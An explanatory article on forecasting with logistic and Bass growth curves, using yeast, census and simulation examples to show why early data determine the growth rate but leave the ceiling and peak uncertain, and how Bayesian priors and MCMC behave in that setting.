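# Forecasting growth from early data: why the ceiling and peak of a logistic curve are uncertain at first and clearer later

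## Growth curves and what it means to forecast with them

Many quantities grow quickly from a small start, then slow down and level off near a ceiling. Examples include the number of cells in a culture, the number of people who own a new appliance, and the running total of cases in an epidemic wave. A growth curve is a formula for the whole course of such a quantity. Statisticians use growth curves to describe growth that has ended and to forecast growth that is still under way from the data so far. Forecasting is harder because the forecaster wants to know how high the quantity will go and when it will grow fastest, usually well before either has happened.

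The pattern appears in hourly measurements of the amount of yeast in a growing culture, which T. Carlson published in 1913 and the University of Arizona's *Data Set for CHAPTER 2* reproduces. The amount was 9.6 units at the start, 71.1 after four hours, 350.7 after eight, 594.8 after twelve and 661.8 after eighteen. It grew by half or more in each of the first five hours, but by only a third of one per cent in the last hour.

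### The logistic curve

If nothing held the yeast back, each unit would produce new yeast at a constant rate k, and the amount y would grow exponentially: y' = k y, where y' is the growth per unit of time. Food and space run out, though, so the equation needs a brake. The logistic equation supplies one by multiplying exponential growth by the share of the room still free:

y' = k y (1 − y/L)

Here L is the ceiling, the level at which growth stops. (Ecologists call it the carrying capacity, and marketing researchers the market potential.) While y is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The bracket falls to one half at half the ceiling and to zero at the ceiling, so the proportional growth rate y'/y falls in a straight line from k to zero as y rises from zero to L. Pierre-François Verhulst, the Belgian mathematician who devised the equation, chose a straight line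 because it was simple. He conceded that one could make infinitely many hypotheses about how the rate declines, in a passage translated in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997).

Solving the equation takes three steps. Moving everything that contains y to one side gives dy/[y(1 − y/L)] = k dt, and the left side splits into dy/y + dy/(L − y). Integrating both sides then gives ln[y/(L − y)] = k(t − t0), where t0 is the moment at which y equals L − y, that is, at which the quantity has reached half its ceiling. Solving for y yields the S-shaped logistic curve:

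y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Raising the ceiling L stretches the curve vertically. Far below the ceiling, the quantity multiplies by e^k in each unit of time, where k is the growth rate, and a larger k compresses the whole S into a shorter span. Changing the inflection point t0 shifts the curve along the time axis without changing its shape. The British statistician Udny Yule, whose 1925 address Shulman also excerpts, calculated that the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/k units of time.

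The curve with L ≈ 663 units, k ≈ 0.55 per hour and t0 ≈ 7.8 hours passes within 8 units of all nineteen yeast readings. At that k, growth from 10% to 90% of L takes about eight hours.

A quantity's maturity, u = y/L, is the share of its ceiling it has reached. The yeast's maturity was about 11% at hour four and 53% at hour eight.

So far y has been a running total, but many records instead give the new units in each period, such as sales this year, cases this week or yeast growth this hour. Either form can be computed from the other, by adding up the new units or by subtracting successive totals. Plotted over time, the total forms an S-shaped curve, while the new units form a bell-shaped curve that rises to a peak and then falls.

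The bell peaks when y = L/2, because growth per unit of time, k y (1 − y/L), is a parabola in y with its maximum there. The peak falls at t0 and has height k × L/2 × 1/2 = kL/4. For the yeast, that is about 91 units per hour at 7.8 hours. The largest hourly gain in Carlson's record was 93.4 units, between hours seven and eight. Forecasting the peak's date therefore means forecasting t0, and forecasting its height requires both k and L.

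### From populations to products

Verhulst came to the problem through his former teacher Adolphe Quetelet, who knew that extrapolating exponential growth leads to impossible populations. In his first paper, published in 1838, Verhulst argued that scarcer food would bring a population "closer and closer to a steady state", as translated in MacTutor's *Pierre François Verhulst*. In 1845 he named the curve and estimated its parameters by fitting it through three observed points.

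Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, calls the method hazardous with only twenty or thirty years of data, and Verhulst's estimates bear this out. Verhulst calculated a ceiling of 6.6 million for Belgium from its population in 1815, 1830 and 1845, and a similar exercise for France gave 40 million. When Cramer wrote, Belgium had 10.2 million people and France had 58.7 million. In 1847 Verhulst changed the term that slows growth, which raised his Belgian ceiling to 9.5 million. (MacTutor gives 9.4 million and attributes it to the 1845 paper.) Camille Peney later repeated the estimate with newer counts and got 13.7 million.

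The work was then forgotten. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, at Johns Hopkins University, found the same curve independently in 1920 while looking for a formula for the population of the United States. Over the next twenty years, Pearl and his collaborators applied it to a wide range of growing things, from fruit flies to cantaloupes.

The curve's best-known relative comes from marketing. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Frank Bass proposed a model of first purchases in which the timing of a purchase depends on how many people have already bought. If m is the size of the market and y the number of adopters so far, then

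y' = (p + q y/m)(m − y)

The first bracket is the rate at which each person who has yet to buy does so, and the second is the number of such people. In the rate, the coefficient of innovation, p, is a constant propensity to buy regardless of what others do. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures the influence of earlier buyers, through word of mouth for instance, and its effect grows with the share of the market that already owns the product. When p = 0, the equation becomes the logistic, with growth rate q and ceiling m.

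When p is positive, sales can start from zero, because innovators need no one to copy, whereas a logistic quantity that starts at zero stays there. The peak also comes before half the market has bought. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, places it ln(q/p)/(p + q) after launch if q exceeds p. If p is larger, sales are highest at launch and then decline, a pattern that Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn illustrate with blockbuster films in *The Bass Model*. Their worked example is a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and a market of 16 million. With those values, the peak comes about 2.8 periods after launch, when 38% of the eventual buyers have bought.

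### Fitting a finished curve and forecasting from its first part

Bass applied the model to historical data for eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the sales peak and its timing well. He also used it to make a long-range forecast of colour television sales. Both tasks use the same equation, but they can differ greatly depending on the fitting window, which is the part of the series used to estimate the curve.

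Once growth is over, the data cover the slow start, the steep middle and the flattening. The ceiling is then nearly visible in the data, and the last yeast reading, for example, is within 0.2% of the fitted L. A forecast is made while the quantity is still growing, so the data end before the ceiling. The forecaster can estimate the ceiling only by assuming that the slowdown still to come will follow the formula. Maturity, the share of L reached so far, is also unknown because calculating it requires L.

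The American census shows that a curve can fit past counts well and still forecast poorly. Pearl and Reed fitted a logistic curve to the counts from 1790 to 1910, and its ceiling was 197.3 million. Twenty years later, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared it with three new counts. It was 1.6% too high for 1920, 0.3% too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940. They then fitted a second logistic to all sixteen counts, which lowered the ceiling to 184.0 million. The second curve typically deviated from the counts by 0.9 million people, compared with 1.4 million for the first. They judged that both curves fitted very well but declined to say which would forecast better.

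Later counts, which Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data* lists, settled the matter.

| | Curve fitted to 1790–1910 | Curve fitted to 1790–1940 | Census count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 148.7 million | 143.8 million | 151.3 million |
| 2000 | 184.7 million | 174.3 million | 281.4 million |
| Ceiling | 197.3 million | 184.0 million | – |

The curve with the closer fit gave the worse forecast in both years, and by 2000 the population had passed both ceilings by more than 80 million. The failure is even plainer in the series of new units. Growth on the 1920 curve peaks around 1914, at some 15 million people per decade, but the country added nearly 32 million in the 1990s.

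Pearl and colleagues had qualified their forecast by saying that a population will keep to its curve only if the conditions of its growth do not change seriously. Their forecast could have missed because they estimated a fixed ceiling badly or because the ceiling moved, and we cannot tell which from the counts alone. A longer record does not make the estimated ceiling reliable either. Texas A&M University's logistic fit to the counts up to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million, but it starts from 7.8 million people in 1790, twice the census count.

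Waiting for the curve to flatten would remove most of the difficulty, but the forecast would also lose most of its value. Lilien and colleagues note that a firm can estimate the Bass parameters well only after several observations of actual sales, by which time it has already made its critical investment decisions.

### Putting probabilities on a ceiling

A forecaster who has to commit early needs a range of ceilings with probabilities attached, which can be expressed in the terms of Bayesian statistics. The starting point is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under given parameter values. Suppose that yeast readings scatter around the true curve with a standard deviation of 5 units. The final reading of 661.8 is then quite probable if the ceiling is 663, but practically impossible if the ceiling is 900 and the other two parameters stay the same. Least squares picks the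 curve with the smallest sum of squared deviations, which is also the curve with the highest likelihood when the noise is normally distributed and of constant size.

The prior is the probability distribution over the parameters before seeing the data. A brewer whose earlier cultures all levelled off between 500 and 800 units could put most of the prior probability for the next culture's ceiling in that range. The posterior is the distribution after seeing the data. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. If the only possible ceilings are 600 and 700, equally probable beforehand, and the data are four times as probable under 700, then the posterior probability of 700 is 80%.

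A credible interval is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability. If the 90% credible interval for the ceiling runs from 640 to 690 units, there is a 90% probability that the ceiling lies in that range, given the model, the prior and the data.

How narrow such an interval can become depends on whether the data can determine the parameter at all, a property statisticians call identifiability. There are two kinds. A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine it uniquely, which depends only on the model's equations. If a model defines the ceiling as the number of households times the share of them that will ever buy, sales figures can at best determine the product, and no amount of sales data will separate the two factors. The logistic curve's parameters are structurally identifiable, since three exact readings at equal intervals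 are enough to calculate L, k and t0.

A parameter is practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data at hand determine it to a useful precision. Applied to Carlson's yeast data, Verhulst's three-point method gives a ceiling of 664 units from the readings at hours 0, 9 and 18, but 178 from those at hours 0, 2 and 4, and about 2,080 from those at hours 1, 3 and 5.

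## Why early observations reveal the growth rate but not the ceiling

The two early three-point estimates of the yeast's ceiling L, 178 and about 2,080 units, come with growth rates k of 0.61 and 0.48 per hour. Readings from hours 0, 9 and 18, which span nearly the whole climb, give a growth rate of 0.54. Data from the first five hours therefore give both estimates of k to within 13% of the full-series value, while the two estimates of L differ by a factor of almost twelve. The higher growth rate also goes with the lower ceiling. This pattern follows from the logistic formula, so it isn't specific to yeast or to methods that use only three readings.

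### How the ceiling enters an early reading

Far below its ceiling, a logistic quantity follows an exponential, E = A exp(kt), where A is the level of that exponential at time zero. The whole logistic curve can be written in terms of E. Setting A = L exp(−k t0) in the usual formula and rearranging gives

y = E / (1 + E/L), or equivalently 1/y = 1/E + 1/L

The second version keeps growth and ceiling in separate terms. At 1% maturity, 1/L is only a hundredth of 1/y, so almost everything about the reading comes from E. To see how much the ceiling matters, change L slightly while A and k stay constant. Differentiating both sides gives dy/y² = dL/L², and therefore

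dy/dL = (y/L)² = u²

where u is maturity, as before. The square makes the effect very small at first. Raising the ceiling by 100 units lifts a reading at 10% maturity by about one unit, and a reading at 1% maturity by a hundredth of a unit.

Doubling the ceiling multiplies the reading by 1/(1 − u/2), and removing the ceiling multiplies it by 1/(1 − u).

| Maturity of the reading | Rise if the ceiling doubles | Rise if there is no ceiling |
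|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 11% |
| 25% | 14% | 33% |
| 50% | 33% | 100% |

At hour 4, the fitted curve for the yeast gives 73 units, and a curve with the same A and k but twice the ceiling gives 77. Carlson's reading was 71.1. His readings differ from the fitted curve by up to 8 units, so the 4-unit difference between the two curves is well within the scatter.

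*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point, that early data carry much information about growth but little or none about damping, the paper's term for the brake in the equation. On the yeast's fitted curve, the proportional growth rate, k(1 − u), falls from about 0.54 in the first hour to 0.47 in the fifth. The rates calculated from successive readings are 0.65, 0.46, 0.49, 0.41 and 0.52. A forecaster at hour 5 would have to detect a decline of 0.07 in a series that can change by more than 0.1 from one hour to the next.

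The comparison should hold A constant because early data determine A fairly well. Doubling L while holding the inflection point t0 constant would also double A, and with it every reading, which makes the ceiling look easier to estimate than it is. A curve with twice the ceiling and the same A reaches its inflection point later by ln 2/k, the time the quantity takes to double in its early phase. A forecaster who cannot tell L from 2L therefore also cannot tell whether the peak will come one doubling time later.

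### How the sensitivities swap

Growth data usually span several orders of magnitude, so it helps to work with logarithms and ask by what percentage a reading changes when a parameter changes by one per cent. The sensitivities of ln y are then

- u to ln L,
- 1 − u to ln A,
- t(1 − u) to k.

When a curve has reached 10% of its ceiling L, a 1% higher L raises the reading by 0.1%, while a 1% higher A, the scale of the early exponential growth, raises it by 0.9%. Early readings also become more sensitive to the growth rate k as time passes, because a small difference in the rate compounds. Near the ceiling, a 1% higher L raises readings by almost 1%, and A and k have almost no effect.

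Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues (2018) found this swap in *Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability in nonlinear biological models*, using a logistic curve that climbs to its ceiling over 30 units of time as one of their examples. They calculated which combination of growth rate and ceiling the measurements determine. For measurements up to time 10, it was almost exactly the growth rate alone, and from time 20 onwards it was the ceiling.

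In *Sensitivity Functions and Their Uses in Inverse Problems*, Banks, Dediu and Ernstberger (2007) compared estimates from early and late data on a logistic curve. They generated data from a curve with a ceiling of 17.5, a growth rate of 0.7 and a starting value of 0.1, and added no noise, so the only errors came from the computer's numerical solution of the equation. They then fitted all three parameters by least squares, starting the search from four different guesses. With data from the first unit of time, when the quantity climbs from 0.6% to 1.1% of its ceiling, all four searches put the growth rate within 1% of the true value, but the estimated ceilings were 10.7, 16.9, 26.8 and 34.2. With data from times 15 to 25, when the curve is above 99% of its ceiling, all four searches put the ceiling within 0.1% of the true value, but the estimated growth rates ranged from 0.55 to 1.78.

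That the early ceilings depended on the starting guess is telling. The sum of squares was so flat in the direction of L that the search stopped more or less where it happened to be. (Banks and colleagues keep the starting value constant rather than A, which multiplies u² by a factor of 1 − exp(−kt). The factor is close to 1 once the quantity has grown several-fold.)

### Fisher information

To turn sensitivities into a precision, one also has to know how noisy the readings are. Fisher information combines the two. With one unknown parameter, it is the sum over all readings of the squared sensitivity divided by the variance of the noise:

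I = Σ sᵢ²/σᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the change in reading i per unit change in the parameter, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its noise. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is then about 1/√I, and no unbiased method can do better. Because sᵢ is squared, a reading that responds a tenth as strongly to the ceiling carries a hundredth of the information about it.

This example is invented, and its figures come from the formulas above. A forecaster has four readings of a logistic quantity, taken five, four, three and two units of time before the inflection point, where the unit of time is 1/k. Each reading has a relative noise of 5%. The quantity's maturity at the four readings is only 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7% and 11.9%, even though it grows eighteen-fold over this window.

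Suppose first that the forecaster knows A and k exactly and must estimate only the ceiling. At each of the four readings, the sensitivity of ln y to ln L equals the maturity. The squares of the four maturities add up to 0.0168, and 84% of that sum comes from the last reading. Dividing the sum by 0.05² gives an information of 6.7, so the standard error of ln L is 0.39. An error of that size puts the estimated ceiling too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

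No forecaster knows A and k exactly. With several unknown parameters, Fisher information becomes a matrix, and each entry adds up the products of the sensitivities to a pair of parameters. Inverting the matrix gives the variances of the estimates. Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, point out that a model is structurally identifiable exactly when this matrix has full rank, and is therefore invertible. The matrix for the four readings is barely invertible. The standard error of ln L rises from 0.39 when A and k are known to 1.41 when they are estimated, so L is uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction. The same readings determine the growth rate to within 6%. The standard error of the inflection date is 1.7 units of time, and the true date is 2 units after the last reading.

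### Why a slightly lower growth rate looks like a ceiling

The jump from 0.39 to 1.41 means that more than nine tenths of the information about the ceiling is lost once A and k are also unknown. A higher ceiling would raise the last reading most, the one before it less, and the first two hardly at all. A slightly higher growth rate combined with a slightly lower A has nearly the same effect. Only the part of the ceiling's effect that changes in k and A cannot reproduce helps to estimate L, and that part is a slight bend in the series beyond its level and slope. In the example, the errors in ln L and k have a correlation of −0.92, so an estimate of k that is too low almost always comes with a ceiling that is too high. The yeast triples showed the same pairing.

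Refitting the example with the wrong ceiling shows how closely a wrong curve can match the true one. The table compares the true curve, which has a ceiling of 100, with two alternatives: a logistic curve with a ceiling of 50 and an exponential with no ceiling. For each alternative, A and k take the values that bring it closest to the true curve at the four readings.

| Time from true inflection point (units of 1/k) | Ceiling 100 (true) | Ceiling 50, k 4% higher | No ceiling, k 4% lower |
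|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| −4 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.78 |
| −3 | 4.74 | 4.84 | 4.64 |
| −2 (last reading) | 11.9 | 11.7 | 12.1 |
| 0 | 50 | 35 | 83 |
| +2 | 88 | 48 | 567 |

Within the fitting window, both rival curves stay within 2.3% of the true curve, a gap less than half the noise in a single reading. Even if all four readings fell exactly on the true curve, the curve with half the true ceiling would have 76% of the true curve's likelihood, and the exponential, which has no ceiling, would have 79%. Yet two units after the inflection point, the forecasts range from 48 to 567.

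This also shows the limits of the standard error of 1.41. It rests on a linear approximation, under which an infinite ceiling would lie infinitely many standard errors away. But such a ceiling fits the data almost as well as the true one. The uncertainty is therefore lopsided. L cannot be lower than the last reading, because the quantity only grows, but the readings set no upper limit.

*Think before you fit* (2025), an introduction to identifiability for biologists, warns that weakly identifiable parameters can undermine predictions beyond the data used to fit the model. A forecaster who needs only the value at −1, one unit after the last reading, could use any of the three curves without much harm, since they give 23, 27 and 32. But their forecasts at +2 differ by a factor of twelve, so accurate short-range forecasts are no evidence that a curve has the right ceiling.

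Taking more readings at the same times reduces the uncertainty slowly. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent readings, so reducing the standard error of ln L from 1.41 to 0.14 would take a hundred readings at each of the four times. A laboratory could perhaps do this by growing a hundred cultures, but a company has one sales figure per quarter and a country has one census per decade. Waiting for later readings is far more effective, because the squared sensitivity to the ceiling rises steeply with maturity.

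The calculation also makes the ceiling easier to estimate by assuming that the relative growth rate falls in a straight line as the quantity grows, as it does in a logistic curve. Sandberg and colleagues describe S-shaped curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling, so even perfect early data would contain no information about L.

### Additive and relative noise

The example used relative noise, which is proportional to the size of the reading, as in a survey that misses about one owner in twenty. Additive noise has the same absolute size at every reading, like the error of a balance that is accurate to the nearest gram. Sandberg and colleagues argue that additive noise is more likely to spoil an early estimate of damping. The estimate requires dividing growth by the level, y'/y, and a fixed error distorts this ratio badly when the level is small.

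The four readings support this, with a qualification. If the noise is additive and the same size for every reading, at 5% of the last one, then the last reading is as precise as before, but the noise in the first is 89% of its value.

| Noise in the four readings | Standard error of ln L, A and k known | Standard error of ln L, all three estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Relative, 5% of each reading | 0.39 | 1.41 |
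| Additive, 5% of the last reading | 0.41 | 6.2 |

If A and the growth rate k are known, the type of noise hardly matters, because nearly all the information about the ceiling comes from the last reading. If A, k and the ceiling are all unknown, the change in noise more than quadruples the ceiling's standard error. The forecaster then needs the early readings to estimate k. If they are too noisy for that, the forecaster cannot tell a slowdown from a lower k, and even k has a standard error of 45%. Early readings therefore reveal k only if their errors are small relative to the readings themselves.

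But the size of the noise matters as much as its type. If the additive noise were only 5% of the first reading, the later readings would be very precise, and the standard error of ln L would be 0.35, a quarter of its value under relative noise.

The same distinction determines whether two curves look alike on a plot. The blog post *Distinguishing logistic curves* plots a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and a growth rate of 1 up to its inflection point, alongside the exponential 0.51 exp(0.69t). On an ordinary scale, the gap between them never exceeds 2% of the ceiling, so with additive noise of a few per cent of the ceiling, one could not tell them apart without many readings. But five units before the inflection point, the exponential is 2.4 times as high as the logistic, a difference that would be obvious with 5% relative noise. The post's second pair stops when the logistic reaches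 a quarter of its ceiling, and the matching exponential is 0.64 exp(0.85t). The gap is then at most 0.4% of the ceiling, and the ratio five units before the inflection point falls to 1.4. Shortening the window makes the exponential fit the logistic more closely in both absolute and relative terms, and brings its growth rate closer to the true one.

A forecaster also has to decide which type of noise the series has, and this choice can change the stated precision even when it barely changes the estimate. *An Inverse Problem Statistical Methodology Summary* (Banks, Davidian and colleagues, 2008) used simulated data with additive noise that covered the whole of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 17.5. Ordinary least squares, which suits additive noise, and a weighted version, which suits relative noise, both estimated the ceiling at 17.50. But the weighted version gave a standard error about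 an eleventh of the correct one. A plot of the deviations from the fitted curve can reveal this mistake. If the deviations fan out as the fitted values rise, the noise is not additive. Four early readings give little to plot, so in practice the forecaster has to choose based on how the data were collected.

### The same uncertainty as a map

Sandberg and colleagues mapped the uncertainty by taking a slightly noisy S-curve and calculating the mean squared error of the fit for every combination of ceiling and inflection date, repeating the calculation as more data arrived. At first, a large region of the map fits equally well. The region later narrows to a long trench, which shrinks to a single low point at the true values only when enough of the curve is visible. They compare the trench to Rosenbrock's banana function, a standard test problem on which fitting algorithms tend to move slowly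 along the valley floor without finding its lowest point.

Once the early data have fixed A and the growth rate k, any pair of ceiling L and midpoint t0 that satisfies L = A exp(k t0) fits those data about equally well. When L is plotted against t0, these pairs form an exponential curve, along which the ceiling doubles each time the midpoint moves one doubling time later.

Sharp and colleagues drew maps of this kind for the growth rate and ceiling of coral regrowing on a reef after a disturbance. From field data, they took a growth rate of 0.91 per year, a starting cover of 0.72% of the area and a ceiling of 79.7%. They simulated 30 readings with additive noise of 2.3 percentage points, assumed that the starting cover was known, and outlined the region of parameter values compatible with the data at the 95% level. With half the readings at 2.7 years and half at 6.8 years, the region was "extremely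 wide", though still closed, and the best estimate was relatively poor. The region narrowed when they replaced the 2.7-year readings with readings at 11 years, or spread the 30 readings over all three dates.

This is weaker evidence about early data than it may seem. By their parameters, the coral is at 10% of its ceiling at 2.7 years and 83% at 6.8 years, well past the inflection point. Their wide region lacks data from the plateau. Their explanation of the readings at 2.7 years applies more directly to an early forecast: when cover is far below its ceiling, readings may be effectively independent of the ceiling and so carry no information about it.

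## What Bayesian estimation does when the data say little

Least squares returns a single curve even when many others fit almost as well. Bayesian estimation keeps all of them, weights each by its prior probability times its likelihood, and gives their spread. That suits an early forecast, but it doesn't add information. The four early readings in the previous section rule out low ceilings but not high ones, so the probability that the posterior assigns to high ceilings comes from the prior.

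### The likelihood of an infinite ceiling

In the formula y = E/(1 + E/L), the term E/L shrinks to zero as the ceiling L grows, so y approaches the exponential E. For very high ceilings, the likelihood therefore levels off at that of a pure exponential instead of falling to zero. For the four readings, the best exponential has 79% of the true curve's likelihood, and so does a logistic curve with a ceiling a million times too high.

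A forecaster who has no idea of the ceiling might choose a flat prior, which gives every value of L the same density. The posterior density is then proportional to the likelihood. Converting it to probabilities requires dividing by the total area under it, but that area is infinite because the likelihood levels off at 0.79 as L grows. Statisticians call such a posterior improper, and it cannot give a probability for any statement about the ceiling.

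A prior that is flat in ln L also fails, though more slowly. It gives the range from 100 to 200 the same weight as the range from 1,000 to 2,000, so every further doubling of the ceiling adds the same amount to the area, and the total grows without limit.

A prior with infinite total weight can be used if the integral of prior times likelihood is finite, according to *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010). For a uniform prior, the area under the likelihood must therefore be finite, as *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence* (2026) states. A flat prior on the mean of normally distributed readings meets this condition because the likelihood falls toward zero on both sides. A flat prior on the ceiling fails it however many readings there are. If the series in the example continued to the inflection point, with six readings instead of four, the best exponential would have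 only about one seven-millionth of the true curve's likelihood. The area would still be infinite, but the tail would be negligible under any upper limit on the ceiling short of millions of times its true value, whereas no such limit is safe at 12% maturity.

Where the likelihood is flat, the posterior density is proportional to the prior density, so the posterior's upper tail has the same shape as the prior's. This holds even if the model is identified in the broadest sense, which the blog post *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) defines as having a proper posterior. Capping the ceiling at a trillion units is enough to meet that definition.

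In studies of growing tumours, the data have set a firmer lower limit than upper limit on the ceiling. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) analysed 22 simulated observations of tumour spheroids, small balls of cancer cells, covering the first five days of growth. The observations showed that the maximum size must exceed the observed sizes but set no upper limit. In *A closer look at parameter identifiability* (2023), tumour data constrained the lower end of the ceiling's posterior well, but the upper end generally depended on whether the prior was flat in the ceiling, L, or in ln L.

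The lower limit is easy to build into the prior. *A two-parameter, minimal-data model to predict dengue cases* (2025), on an outbreak in Florida, uses a normal prior for the final number of cases, cut off below the number already reported. When nothing is known about the spread, the prior has a very large variance, which makes it nearly non-informative. Such a prior is proper, but it is nearly flat in L over the range that early data leave open, so its width has the same effect as an upper limit.

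Modellers sometimes treat the prior's upper bound on the ceiling as a formality. *Optimal quantification of contact inhibition in cell populations* (2017), for example, uses a uniform prior whose upper bound "could be arbitrarily large". The bound hardly matters once the data include the plateau. With only early data, changing it leaves the most probable ceiling the same but shifts the median and the upper percentiles.

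### The same readings under different priors

The example with four readings shows how much the choice matters. The figures below are approximations for that invented example, not published results, and they rest on three simplifications. First, the calculation uses 1/L instead of L. Far below the ceiling, ln y is approximately ln E − E/L, which is a straight line in 1/L, so the likelihood is close to a normal curve in 1/L. A pure exponential is the point 1/L = 0. Second, the priors for ln A and k are flat, since the readings determine both fairly well. Third, the best estimate of the ceiling is assumed to equal the true value, which favors the forecaster.

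The ratio of the true ceiling to L then has the same standard error as ln L, 1.41. A normal approximation with that standard error gives the exponential, for which the ratio is zero, a likelihood 78% as high as the true curve's. Fitting the exponential directly gives 79%.

The table gives the posterior percentiles of the ceiling as multiples of its true value. The last column extends the series to the inflection point, where six readings reduce the standard error to 0.16.

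| Prior | 5th percentile, 12% maturity | Median, 12% maturity | 95th percentile, 12% maturity | 95th percentile, 50% maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in 1/L | 0.29 | 0.70 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Flat in ln L, up to 100 times the truth | 0.45 | 4.9 | 73 | 1.4 |
| Flat in ln L, up to 1,000 times the truth | 0.51 | 14 | 650 | 1.4 |
| Flat in L, up to 100 times the truth | 4.7 | 49 | 95 | 1.5 |

At 12% maturity, the intervals from the first three priors have lower ends within a factor of two of each other, but their upper ends differ by a factor of more than 100. Raising the cut-off tenfold raises the 95th percentile about ninefold. At 50% maturity, all three priors give nearly the same interval.

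The prior flat in L does worst. Its 90% credible interval runs from 4.7 to 95 times the true ceiling, so it excludes the true ceiling even though that value fits the data best. Because this prior is uniform up to 100 times the true value, it puts about 95% of its probability on ceilings more than five times the true value, and four early readings cannot outweigh that.

The prior flat in 1/L needs no upper limit, because the probability of exceeding a given ceiling halves each time that ceiling doubles. But a forecaster who uses it for all ceilings above the last reading puts half the probability below twice that reading, and so assumes, before looking at the shape of the curve, an even chance that growth is already past its inflection point. In the example, the last reading is 11.9 and the true ceiling is 100, while the prior's median is about 24 and its 95th percentile about 240. The four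 readings raise these figures to 70 and 600, mainly by ruling out the lowest ceilings. Sandberg and colleagues also arrive at a guess of twice the current level, by assuming that an unknown ceiling follows a Pareto distribution, but they add that they regularly see ceilings far above that guess.

### Two simulations in which the prior does much of the work

Sandberg and colleagues also tested Bayesian estimation on simulated data. The true curve had a ceiling (L) of 1, a growth rate (k) of 1 and its inflection point (t0) at time 0. They took five readings, at times −5 to −1, and added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They used uniform priors from 0 to 4 for k, from 0 to 2 for L and from −4 to 4 for t0. They repeated the procedure 500 times, with new noise each time.

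With the growth rate k unknown, the posterior value of the ceiling L averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When the researchers fixed k at its true value, the average was 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19. They conclude that knowing more about the process improves the estimate of the ceiling, but warn that the estimate from a single trial is far more uncertain than these averages.

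The accurate averages don't show that data stopping at 27% maturity are enough to estimate L, because the prior on L was already centred on the true value, 1. A forecaster who ignored all five readings and gave the prior mean would have been exactly right every time. The prior also prevented any estimate from exceeding 2.

The Fisher information from the previous section indicates roughly how much the readings contributed. For this design, the standard error of ln L is about 2 with k known and about 7 with k unknown. The noise is additive, and at time −5 it is more than seven times the size of the reading. Both standard errors are very large compared with a prior that allows at most twice the true ceiling. The test suggests that knowing k helps, but it provides little evidence of how well five early readings can locate a ceiling when the forecaster doesn't already know roughly where it is.

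Choi, Chen and Harring (2019), in *Logistic Growth Modeling with Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation*, ran a simulation in which the prior was centred far from the true value. They simulated groups of 50, 100 or 200 people, each with a separate logistic learning curve. On average, the curves rose from 20 to 80 and had their inflection point at time 10. For the average upper level, they used one of the priors they describe as uninformative, a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a variance of 10. The true value of 80 was therefore 22 standard deviations from the prior mean.

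When each person was measured five times, all at or before the average inflection point, the estimated upper level averaged 21 for groups of 50, 34 for groups of 100 and 45 for groups of 200. When the measurements were spread over the whole climb, the average rose to 79 for groups of 100 or more but stayed at 21 for groups of 50, even though two of the five measurements fell on the plateau.

Choi and colleagues recommend samples of at least 100 and either a fixed value or an informative prior for the upper level. They did not rerun the simulation under other priors, so their results cannot separate the effect of the prior from that of sample size. But 50 people measured twice on a plateau should be enough to locate it, so the prior is the more likely explanation. The estimated average probably stayed near the prior, and the model fit the gap as large differences between people.

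### Curved ridges and the algorithms that explore them

The posterior for a growth curve has no simple formula, so forecasters usually compute it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm takes small random steps through the possible parameter values and, if it works, spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The recorded positions, called draws, then approximate the posterior.

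Early growth data make the posterior hard to sample. The combinations of ceiling L and inflection date t0 that fit well lie along the curve L = A exp(k t0), where k is the early growth rate and A is the value of the early exponential at time zero. Where the prior is fairly flat, the posterior has a narrow ridge along this curve. The ridge steepens as the inflection date gets later, and a delay of eight doubling times makes it 256 times as steep. Steps large enough to make progress on the steep part overshoot the ridge on the shallow part. With small steps, the sampling algorithm may never reach the far end, and its draws will then understate the uncertainty in the ceiling.

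The chapter *Problematic Posteriors* in the user guide for Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian computation, shows the same problem in a simpler model. The model describes 100 data points by the sum of two constants, so the data determine the sum but neither constant. Without priors on the constants, the posterior is an endless straight ridge. Stan's algorithm simulates a particle sliding over the posterior, and on this ridge it needed about 1,400 small steps per draw. The 5th and 95th percentiles of one constant were about −2,300 and 6,000. Normal priors with a standard deviation of 10 reduced the number of steps to about 150 and narrowed the range to between −12 and 12. With a single constant in place of the two, each draw took 3 steps. All three versions estimated the sum correctly.

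The guide also warns that a very vague prior solves the problem only in theory, because the algorithm still has to explore the whole ridge. A visible failure is preferable to what can happen with Gibbs sampling, an older method that can appear to run smoothly on the same model without exploring the ridge at all. *Illustration of simple problematic posteriors* describes draws that range over enormous values as a typical sign of an improper posterior. It advises investigating the posterior before adjusting the algorithm's settings, since no adjustment would have helped in its example.

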